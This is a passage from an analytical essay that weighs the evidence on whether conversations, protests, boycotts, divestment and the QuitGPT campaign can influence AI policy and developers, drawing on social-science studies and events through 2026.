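The researchers then asked whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few combinations and strategies to compare. The 95 percent interval for the first runs from about −0.48 to 0.55,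 so a moderate link is possible.

A direct comparison of the strategies is more convincing. Telling the model to give people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions in the second experiment, but it was the worst of the eight strategies at producing signatures, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6. A mixture of all the strategies did best, adding 23.7. The differences are modest, and even the worst strategy worked, so the choice of method probably matters less than trying at all.

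Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Most Americans already want AI to slow down, so someone who spends an evening winning over a sceptical friend has probably added one more person to a large and inactive majority. It looks like a better use of the time to ask for a specific action from a friend who already agrees.

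Friends have the trust that Wiblin's argument relies on, but few of them can recall facts as quickly as a chatbot or have studied persuasion strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also paid their participants to stay in the conversation. Signing a petition takes less effort than calling a legislator, and legislators' offices discount mass messages, so the petition result doesn't show whether a conversation would lead someone to make the kind of contact most likely to change a vote.

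### Whether opinions spread

Wiblin goes further, arguing that opinions are "surprisingly contagious" and can spread through social networks to people who make decisions. As evidence of a cascade, Wiblin cites the recent shift in attitudes to AI as more people have spoken up. But people who know each other also read the same news, and they often became friends because they already thought alike. In September 2026, millions of Americans heard about the resignation and the warnings from AI companies within a few days, so their views could have changed together without anyone persuading anyone else.

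Experiments can distinguish between these explanations, and the best ones concern voting. For *Is Voting Contagious?* (2008), David Nickerson sent canvassers to households with two registered voters. The canvassers urged whoever opened the door either to vote or, as a control, to recycle. The voting appeal raised turnout among the people who heard it, and about 60 percent as much among the other voters in their households. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Bond, Fariss and colleagues tested messages encouraging people to vote on Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. They estimate that the messages brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Nearly all of the indirect effect was between close friends, who probably also saw each other in person.

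Political behaviour can therefore spread, at least when it is a familiar act that most people approve of and can do that day. Whether a view about AI spreads as well is less certain. A cascade also needs more than some spread. Suppose each person who starts to act brings in R others on average, and each of those brings in R more. The total number of people acting, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R), if R is less than 1.

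The total is two people at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. R must reach 1 for the process to continue until there is no one left to recruit.

R is the number of people someone talks to multiplied by the chance that the conversation leads each of them to act. The conversations in Hackenburg's second experiment raised petition signing by about 20 points. If a friend's request to write a personal letter has a quarter of that effect, or 5 points, because a letter is more work, ten conversations give R = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The first person's letter then leads to one more letter in total. To start a cascade, everyone who wrote would have to ask 20 people who had not already heard the request. Friends of friends overlap, so R tends to fall as a message spreads.

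Ten conversations with friends are still worth having if they double the effect of a letter. In the middle case for a bill to restrain frontier developers, one letter to an undecided state legislator lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in 100 million. The conversations would lower it by about as much again, but only if the friends also lived in districts with undecided legislators and those legislators had not already received many letters.

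The evidence for posting online is weaker. The Facebook experiment suggests that a post will mostly influence the author's close friends, whom the author could also ask directly. Wiblin's main reason for posting is to counter the bot accounts on X. That might work, but congressional offices care whether a message comes from a constituent, and a post seldom shows where its author lives. As fake accounts multiply, officials also have less reason to trust real ones. A poll with 2,140 respondents is better evidence of what the public wants than any number of posts, and officials who read it already know that most people want AI to slow down. A phone call or a visit can show them something the poll can't, which is which of their own voters would act on that view.

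## Studies of protest: what demonstrations change and when they backfire

A march can show lawmakers how many people care enough about AI to protest. It may also attract news coverage, persuade onlookers and introduce supporters to each other. These effects are hard to measure because people protest most where opinion is already shifting toward their view. If a town holds a big rally and then elects a sympathetic candidate, the rally may have caused the result, or both may reflect what voters already thought. Researchers can't assign protests to towns at random, so they look for chance events that change attendance.

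### Rain on Tax Day

On April 15, 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, a new conservative movement called the Tea Party held more than 500 rallies against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. Rain kept others at home, and whether it rained in a county that day had nothing to do with the county's politics, after accounting for how often it rains there in April. *Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) therefore compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with counties that had less. It adjusted for the usual chance of rain, population, region, demographics and earlier election results.

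In the congressional elections of November 2010, Republican candidates received more votes in the dry counties. The difference was equal to 1.04 percent of the population. To turn this into an effect per person, the researchers in essence divided one gap by another:

votes per extra protester = difference in votes ÷ difference in attendance.

Their estimates imply that a dry county of 100,000 people had about 83 more protesters than a similar rainy county, and about 1,040 more Republican votes. That is more than 12 votes for each extra protester, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 21. Votes for Democrats hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have worked mainly by mobilizing people who would not otherwise have voted.

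The rallies also affected Congress before the election. The American Conservative Union scores members of the House on about two dozen votes a year. Members from rainy and dry districts had similar records up to 2008, but in 2010 those from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote out of 24. Democrats in dry districts were also about 9 percentage points more likely to retire.

One afternoon's weather may have had such a lasting effect because the rallies built local organisations. Madestam and colleagues estimate that every 11 extra protesters produced about one extra local organiser, and that dry weather in 2009 roughly doubled attendance at the following year's rally. They doubt that lawmakers were simply learning what voters thought, because the difference between rainy and dry districts persisted. Rain contains no information about opinion, so that difference should have faded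 as lawmakers heard from voters in other ways.

The method works only if rain affects votes solely by keeping protesters away. If rain also kept reporters away, the method would wrongly attribute the effect of reduced coverage to smaller crowds. Local newspapers printed 20 to 25 percent fewer articles about the Tea Party where it rained, though that could also be because the crowds were smaller. Jonathan Mellon's *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (2024) lists nearly 200 other variables that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might cause a similar error.

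Rain also falls on many neighbouring counties at once, so the 2,758 counties provide much less independent evidence than 2,758 unrelated cases would. To check for this, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis using the rain on other April days between 1980 and 2008, and none of those days produced a combined effect as large. But when they measured rain only within ten miles of a district's centre, the results for public opinion and for the 2009 votes in Congress were no longer statistically significant. The study provides stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

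The Tea Party also had an advantage that AI campaigners lack, since its supporters had an obvious party to reward at the next election.

### Young strikers and civil rights marchers

A German study suggests that protest can work even when most of the protesters cannot vote. In 2019, pupils across Germany skipped school to join Fridays for Future, a movement demanding faster action on climate change. *The Power of Youth* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2022) estimated local participation from mobile phone data and a list of nearly 4,000 protests, and found that the Green Party gained more votes where participation was stronger. This seems to be partly because children influenced their parents. Local newspapers also wrote more about the environment, and Green politicians posted more about the climate.

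Fabel and colleagues used several methods to separate the effect of the strikes from the existing politics of each place, but none was as close to random assignment as the rain. The strikers also had a political party that already shared their goals.

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) found that the effect of protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972 depended on who used violence. According to a summary on poliscidata, nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Press coverage was most favourable when police or vigilantes attacked peaceful marchers. When protesters started the violence, coverage shifted to crime and control. In 1968, violent protests probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, which may have decided the presidential election.

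The 1968 estimate also relies on rain, in the days after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., and its range is wide. In an interview with Daniela Blei about the research, the political scientist Ryan Enos warned against applying it to the present, because racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues had found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased local support for spending on public schools. So violence does not always backfire, but a movement that most of the public already supports has little to gain by risking it.

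### The price of disruption

Blocking a road annoys people even though it is nonviolent. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people learned about either a moderate protest or an extreme one, meaning one that was harmful to others or highly disruptive. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its cause in five. This was largely true whatever people's politics. They thought the extreme tactics were immoral, felt less connected to the activists and identified with them less.

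The dilemma in the title is that extreme tactics also attract attention. An experiment of this kind doesn't measure that benefit, because every participant hears about the protest. Outside the laboratory, most people never hear about a polite march of 200, so protesters may have to choose between irritating people and going unnoticed.

In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British group that disrupts traffic and public events, spent several days climbing the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group that took no part, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. It rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.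 Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which a radical group makes a moderate one look more reasonable by comparison.

The study had no control group, and a United Nations climate summit was in the news that week. People who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the summit and the motorway disruption, which could produce the same pattern. Even if the disruption caused the whole increase, 2.6 points is a modest gain, and it was in support for an organisation rather than for a policy.

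The two studies can both be right. Disruptive activists may make themselves unpopular while helping their moderate allies, provided the public can tell the groups apart. People may not be able to tell AI campaign groups apart, because far fewer have heard of them than of Friends of the Earth.

### The 3.5 percent figure

Activists often claim that a movement cannot fail once 3.5 percent of the population takes part. The figure comes from data that Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in the data had won if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak.

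These were campaigns to topple a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They often succeed when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, which isn't how campaigns get a legislature to regulate an industry. A policy campaign may need far fewer people if it faces little opposition, and it may fail with far more. In 2020 Chenoweth called the threshold a rule of thumb about the past and pointed to two campaigns that passed it but failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. The pattern also doesn't show that the crowds caused the victories, since people join more readily when a government already looks close to falling.

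In Britain, 3.5 percent of the population is about 2.4 million people, but PauseAI's British branch has a lower target. In one of the two hopeful scenarios in *One year of PauseAI UK*, a million people march in Westminster after an AI disaster, which forces the prime minister to open negotiations on a global pause. About a million people marched through London in February 2003 against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion five weeks later.

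### AI protests up to December 2026

AI protests have grown quickly. According to PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, only two people attended the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). That October, PauseAI and its allies planned protests in seven places in six countries, which *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* advertised as a record. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI counted more than 300 people on a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people joined PauseAI's largest rally so far, on November 21.

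None of these numbers is exact. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands" at the February march, and Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported "hundreds" at the November rally.

*One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. Growth from 300 to 1,000 was faster, with a doubling about every five months. Getting from 1,000 to a million would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years at the seven-month rate. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* calculated that its other scenario, a network of 10,000 dedicated volunteers, would also take about six years. Campaigners who expect superintelligence sooner are relying on a shock to speed up growth.

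Protests in San Francisco have not grown steadily like this. About 200 people joined a march past Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March, according to *Nearly 200 Protesters Demand AI Development Pause in San Francisco* (2026). In September, at the height of public alarm about AI, about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference, according to a count by Torrez (2026) in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

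The protests have probably benefited from news events more than they have influenced the news. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days of the resignation at Anthropic in September. If at least 20,000 did, the November rally drew at most one person for every 20 sign-ups.

The people who do come want different things. PauseAI organised the February march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the present harms of AI, and each supplied about half the marchers. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is an account by a first-time protester who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise enthusiastic about AI and thinks worries about its water use are "dumb". Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to a march on December 5 over misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and data centres, and did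 not mention extinction. Hundreds came (Murden, 2026, *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*). The American walkout of October 20 had a broader base still. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including a nurses' union and the Women's March, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes the rally outside OpenAI that day. Coalitions draw bigger crowds, but a lawmaker watching a march can't tell how many of the marchers would prefer a limit on frontier developers to a ban on new data centres.

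Smaller groups have tried disruption. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before police removed them. The same week, demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into the company's lobby near Seattle and sang, according to *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026). Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, has repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's headquarters, and police have arrested some of its members.

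Other protesters held hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2025, and both companies went on developing advanced AI. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender began another outside Anthropic on November 23, 2026, demanding among other things that the company stop working on recursive self-improvement and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender set eight conditions and would stop if any one were met. Callender was still fasting on the tenth day, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). A hunger strike endangers only the striker, so Feinberg's results on tactics that harm or obstruct other people may not apply to it.

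People on the fringes of the movement have also been accused of violence. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a threat it linked to a former member of Stop AI. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and given up on nonviolence, and that it had warned the police. In April 2026, police arrested a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had posted in its public chat server but had no role in the organisation. A month later, most Americans still thought AI was advancing too fast, so the public did not obviously turn against the cause. But nobody measured how the attack affected the campaign groups' reputation, and lawmakers may have become warier of meeting them.

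In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed a PauseAI UK letter complaining that Google DeepMind had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. This is PauseAI UK's best claim to a result, but *One year of PauseAI UK* describes both events without evidence of why Google acted, and the magazine article that exposed the lapse might have been enough to prompt the change by itself. None of the marches, occupations or fasts has led to a documented change in a law or in a developer's conduct.

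### What one more person adds

The value of joining a march depends on how the march's effect grows with its size. Madestam and colleagues assumed that each extra protester adds the same number of votes. Each doubling of the crowd may instead add the same number of votes, because people might notice 1,000 extra protesters in a crowd of 1,000 but not in a crowd of 100,000.

Suppose that growth from 1,000 marchers to a million would raise the chance of a law restraining frontier developers by 10 percentage points. That is ten doublings, so each doubling adds one point. With n people already marching, the next one adds

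0.01 × log₂((n + 1) / n), or about 0.014 / n.

| People already marching | Chance that one more produces the law, if each doubling counts equally | The same chance, if each person counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 69,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 6.9 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 69 million | 1 in 10 million |

If the law would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, as in the example of the letter to a legislator, the 1,001st marcher lowers it by about one in 700 million under the doubling rule and one in 100 billion under the equal rule. The middle estimate for the letter was one in 100 million, and writing a letter takes less time than marching. The 10-point figure is a guess, and no study of AI protests shows which rule is more accurate. The doubling rule surely exaggerates the value of joining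 very small crowds, since a rally of 100 that no reporter attends may achieve nothing.

Small protests also help movements find organisers. Many founders of local Tea Party groups first met at rallies, and Miller was one of the two people at PauseAI UK's first protest. Most people who attend a tiny protest will not go on to run a national organisation, but they are much more likely to become organisers than people in a crowd of a million. Someone who only stands at the back adds less, but could add more by bringing a friend or helping to plan the next event.

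A participant can also harm the movement. One more peaceful marcher barely changes the coverage of a crowd of 1,000, but one person who attacks a guard could dominate it. The harm is greatest for a small, little-known movement, because the attack may be the first thing many people hear about it.

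## Market records: what cancelling, boycotting and divesting do to companies

Customers can put pressure on a company by refusing to buy from it. If enough of them refuse, the company has less money to spend on whatever they object to. Even if only a few refuse, it may change its conduct to protect its reputation. The climate debate has produced good estimates of how much harm a person can prevent by consuming less, and the same calculation is possible for AI.

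### What one customer withholds

In *The climate mitigation gap* (2017), Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas estimated how much various choices reduce a person's emissions in a rich country.

| Choice | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent saved |
|---|---|
| Having one fewer child | 58.6 a year |
| Living without a car | 2.4 a year |
| Skipping one return flight across the Atlantic | 1.6 per trip |
| Eating a plant-based diet | 0.8 a year |
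| Recycling thoroughly | about 0.2 a year |
| Replacing household light bulbs | about 0.1 a year |

The figure for children is large because it includes emissions from people who are not yet born. The calculation assigns a parent half of a child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's and so on, then spreads the total over the parent's lifetime. It assumes that these descendants will emit at today's rates, so the figure shrinks if economies become cleaner. The rest of the table lists cuts in emissions that someone could make this year.

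Those savings go to people who change their habits, and campaigns have trouble getting anyone to do so. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of campaigns that used information, appeals, comparisons with neighbours and nudges, but no money or regulation. Before correction for publication bias, someone in a campaign group had about a 54 percent chance of behaving better than the control group's average, where 50 percent would mean no effect. After correction, the average effect was zero, with a 98 percent probability under the model that it was exactly zero.

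That probability depends heavily on the correction method. Nearly all the weight went to a method that extrapolates from small studies to large ones, much as Kuper and Bott did for moral licensing. When Hardaker and colleagues left out methods of this type, the data favoured neither a real effect nor zero effect. The largest studies found a tiny benefit, but detecting it reliably would take about 40,100 participants, more than most of those studies had. Some campaigns probably work a little, but someone who urges strangers to copy a personal sacrifice should expect few to do so.

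A chatbot subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is its recent revenue projected over a full year, was $50 billion in October 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The Wall Street Journal reported about the same figure at the end of November. One subscription is therefore

$240 ÷ $50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000005,

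or five billionths of the company's revenue. If 700,000 people cancelled, OpenAI would lose $168 million a year, or about 0.3 percent.

Giving up a car saves 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or one part in 15 billion of the world's yearly emissions. Cancelling a $240 subscription removes a larger share of OpenAI's revenue, about one part in 210 million. Giving up the car is still the better case for individual action, because its emissions are themselves the hazard.

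Business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*), so OpenAI would keep most of its revenue even if every household cancelled. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July, although the total revenue figure in the same story turned out to be too high. A person who helps choose software at work may control more of OpenAI's revenue there than at home, since a firm with 1,000 seats at the consumer price pays $240,000 a year.

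Investors also pay for computing long before customers do. At the valuation of nearly $1.4 trillion that Blake reports, OpenAI is worth about 28 times its annual revenue. If that ratio held, losing $168 million of revenue would lower its value by about $4.7 billion, or 0.3 percent. The drop could be larger if investors took the loss as a sign of more to come.

### What boycotts usually achieve

Brayden King, who studies social movements and companies at Northwestern University, examined boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter of the companies made some concession, but seldom because of lost sales. Many people who say they support a boycott never bought the product, and others keep buying it.

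The best predictor of a concession was how much media attention the boycott received, rather than how many people signed up. King's explanation is that executives worry about the company's reputation, which affects its relations with investors, regulators and staff as well as customers. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he found that companies were more likely to give in if their reputation or sales had already been declining.

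The figure of a quarter is probably too high for boycotts in general, because King's sample includes only those that a big newspaper covered. Some of the companies may also have been about to change anyway. If King is right that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation, someone who cancels can add to the pressure by telling the company or a journalist why.

Boycotts sometimes hurt sales. Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* quotes the historian Rutger Bregman, who attributes the success of the 1977 campaign against Nestlé and the 2023 one against Bud Light to a clear target and plenty of good alternatives, two conditions that chatbots also meet.

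### Selling the shares

Divesting means selling shares in a company, or getting a pension fund or university to sell them, for moral or political reasons. An ordinary person is most likely to own part of the AI industry through a fund that holds companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. Selling those shares takes no money from the companies, since another investor buys them. The sale can hurt a company only by lowering its share price, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing new shares.

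Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated how much more expensive in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). Investors who don't divest have to hold more of the unwanted shares than they otherwise would, and they demand a higher return for the extra risk. In a simplified version of this reasoning, where the unwanted shares are about as volatile as the market, the rise in the yearly return they demand is roughly

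m × s × (w ÷ (1 − w)) × (1 − r²).

Here m is the extra return on shares over safe bonds, s is the unwanted companies' fraction of the stock market, w is the fraction of all wealth held by investors who divest, and r is the correlation between the unwanted shares and the rest of the market. The formula's last factor is small when the unwanted shares move with the rest of the market, because other investors can then swap one for the other with little added risk.

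Suppose investors expect stocks to return 6 percentage points more than safe assets, AI companies make up 10 percent of the market, their returns have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the rest of the market, and owners of 2 percent of all wealth divest. The return that investors require from AI companies then rises by 0.0044 percentage points. A developer raising $10 billion would have to earn its investors about $440,000 more a year, which is too little to stop it from building a data centre. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divesting investors would need to own more than 80 percent of all investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by more than one percentage point. They also could not detect any effect when companies joined or left an index of socially responsible firms.

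They advise investors who care about a company's conduct to keep the shares and vote. This advice is of little use to small savers, because fund managers usually cast the votes, and at Alphabet and Meta the founders hold special shares that give them a majority.

Supporters of divestment reply that it was never meant to work by raising companies' cost of capital. In *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (2013), Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury reviewed earlier campaigns, including those over tobacco and apartheid South Africa. They agreed that the direct financial effects were small but argued that stigma could do substantial harm by making it harder for a company to recruit staff, win contracts and persuade legislators. Almost every campaign they reviewed led to restrictive laws.

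The sanctions laws are weak evidence for the stigma argument, because growing public hostility to apartheid could have produced both the divestment and the sanctions. If the argument is right, divestment by institutions has more effect than divestment by individuals, because a university that announces it has sold its AI shares gets news coverage that a person moving a retirement account to a different fund does not. An ordinary person could contribute by joining a campaign to get a university to divest.

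### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contract

The best test of these ideas in the AI industry so far is QuitGPT, a campaign that began in January 2026 and asked people to cancel ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In a later project, Bleeding the Future, the same organisers describe the boycott's purpose as stopping "political corruption"; catastrophic risk was not its main concern. One grievance was OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to MAGA Inc., a group that supports President Trump, as Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports.

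The boycott grew suddenly at the end of February because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", which could include surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary said he would label the company a risk to national security. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, replacing Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million. Sam Altman said the agreement contained the same core safeguards that Anthropic had demanded, but users spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted guides to moving to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

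The most famous figure from that weekend is a 295 percent rise in Americans deleting the ChatGPT app. It comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) includes it alongside several less dramatic figures.

| Measure, United States | Change |
|---|---|
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT, February 28 | up 775% on the previous day |
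| Deletions of the app, February 28 | up 295% on the previous day |
| Downloads of the app, February 28 | down 13% on the previous day |
| Visits to the website, March 1 | down 17% on the previous week |
| Daily users of the app | down 2% on the previous week |

Lee gives no count of deletions, and few people delete an app on a normal day. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes it each day, a 295 percent rise means about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. Deletions averaged three times their usual level from February 28 to March 3, so the rise lasted beyond one day. But deleting an app doesn't cancel a paid subscription, and many of those who left were not paying. The fall in website visits suggests that the boycott reduced use of OpenAI's products by more than the app figures alone indicate, at least for a few days.

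The campaign's own numbers are larger and harder to interpret. It claimed 2.5 million signatures in early March, according to Alberto, and Everything-PR reports a claim of 700,000 pledges to cancel in June. The two figures probably count different things. Bleeding the Future says the boycott inspired "millions of people" to delete ChatGPT. None of these is a measured number of cancellations. Alberto assumes that 5 percent of users pay. If that share of the 700,000 had been paying $20 a month, their cancellations would cost OpenAI $8.4 million a year, or less than 0.02 percent of its current revenue.

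Alberto also calculated that in a much bigger boycott, if 10 million people left and 5 percent of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. Alberto puts the loss at 0.33 percent of the roughly $30 billion the company then hoped to earn in 2026, but a full year of it would be 0.4 percent.

Even 2.5 million departures would be hard to see among the people who come and go anyway. The March edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of estimates from another app-data company, put ChatGPT's churn (the share of users who stop using an app) at 25 percent, one of the lowest rates among chatbot apps. If a quarter of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users stopped using it in a typical month, that would be 225 million people, or 90 times the number of signatures. The May edition found that about a quarter of lapsed users of AI apps return each month. Some of the people who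 deleted ChatGPT in protest would have stopped using it that spring without a boycott, and some have presumably started using it again.

### Whether ChatGPT recovered

ChatGPT has grown worldwide since the boycott. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported consumer growth across age groups and countries in the quarter that included the Pentagon deal. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February and close to a billion in July (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). By December it had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). OpenAI had announced over 50 million subscribers in February, but that figure excluded business plans, so the number of paying customers may not have doubled.

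ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, so its growth doesn't prove that the boycott had no effect. OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but that happened before the Pentagon deal, so it isn't evidence that the boycott worked.

In the United States, where the QuitGPT boycott was strongest, ChatGPT's share of people using a chatbot app on a given day fell from 45.3 percent in January to 38.1 percent in April, according to Apptopia. But the share was already falling before the boycott took off. Apptopia had earlier estimated that it fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026. That is a loss of 2.5 points a month, compared with 2.4 points a month between January and April. If the two sets of estimates are comparable, the decline did not speed up. Fortune (2026) had reported in early February that Google's Gemini was catching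 up, and that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen in December.

The boycott is more likely to have affected which chatbot people moved to. Gemini's share stayed at about 25 percent from January to April, while Claude's rose from 1.5 percent to 13.1 percent. Claude's share was close to 4 percent in February, so most of the gain came after the Pentagon dispute. Apptopia attributed Claude's success up to the start of March largely to a better product and advertising, and less to the dispute. Claude had climbed from 124th place in Apple's American app store in late January to the top ten before the dispute became news. Nobody has measured how much of the later gain came from people who disliked the contract and how much from people who liked the product.

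By June, ChatGPT's American share had risen for the first time in eleven months, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). But its daily users fell by another 1.7 percent, and its share rose only because rivals such as Grok did worse. Over the same period, The American Bazaar reported that ChatGPT had passed 1.1 billion monthly users worldwide while its market share dropped below 50 percent. The market was growing fast enough that ChatGPT could gain users while losing its dominance.

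### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI amended the contract and announced the new wording on March 2, three days after the deal. The wording, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), states that the Pentagon will not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the system without a new agreement.

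As Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains, the original contract restricted only the use of "private information", which would have left the government free to buy location records or browsing histories from data brokers and analyse them. The revised wording forbids "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, but a court could read either word narrowly. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's confused explanations that week raised more questions about how far the company would go to please the government.

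Public criticism very probably caused the amendment. Axios reports that Altman asked the Pentagon to reopen the contract after a widespread backlash, and he told staff that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". It is much less clear that cancellations played a part, because Altman acted within a weekend, before OpenAI could have known what the boycott would cost. He had spent part of that weekend answering critics' questions on X. Townhall mentions that nearly 500 employees of OpenAI and Google had also signed an open letter about the dispute, and OpenAI had good reason to fear losing researchers because it competes fiercely for them.

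The episode fits King's account of boycotts. The company conceded quickly, while the story was in the news, but it gave up little and kept the contract. The deletions and bad reviews probably added to the embarrassment, but the staff letter and the press coverage alone might well have led to the same amendment. A protection against surveillance also does little to prevent an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes human control.

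### Brockman's withheld millions

QuitGPT's organisers have a better claim to a political result. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that may spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against candidates who favour strict AI regulation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Brockman paid the first $25 million but will not pay the rest.

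The organisers had worked for this outcome. Bleeding the Future assembled more than 50 groups to press politicians to refuse the fund's money and said nothing was more important than making it "toxic". Brockman's explanation is consistent with the campaign having succeeded. He wrote to staff in June that he felt terrible about how the fund kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there, and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time".

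The date of that message helps test the rival explanations. In July, WIRED reported that OpenAI employees had given over $200,000 to an opposing fund, and in September about 100 Democratic campaign workers called on their party to reject the fund's money. Brockman had already told staff in June that he was not planning to give more, so neither event can explain his position then, though they may have stopped him from changing his mind. Discontent among employees, hostile press coverage and the public's growing dislike of data centres all came early enough to matter. The message mentions trouble inside OpenAI, and the part Yildirim quotes doesn't mention customers. QuitGPT may have contributed to that trouble, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

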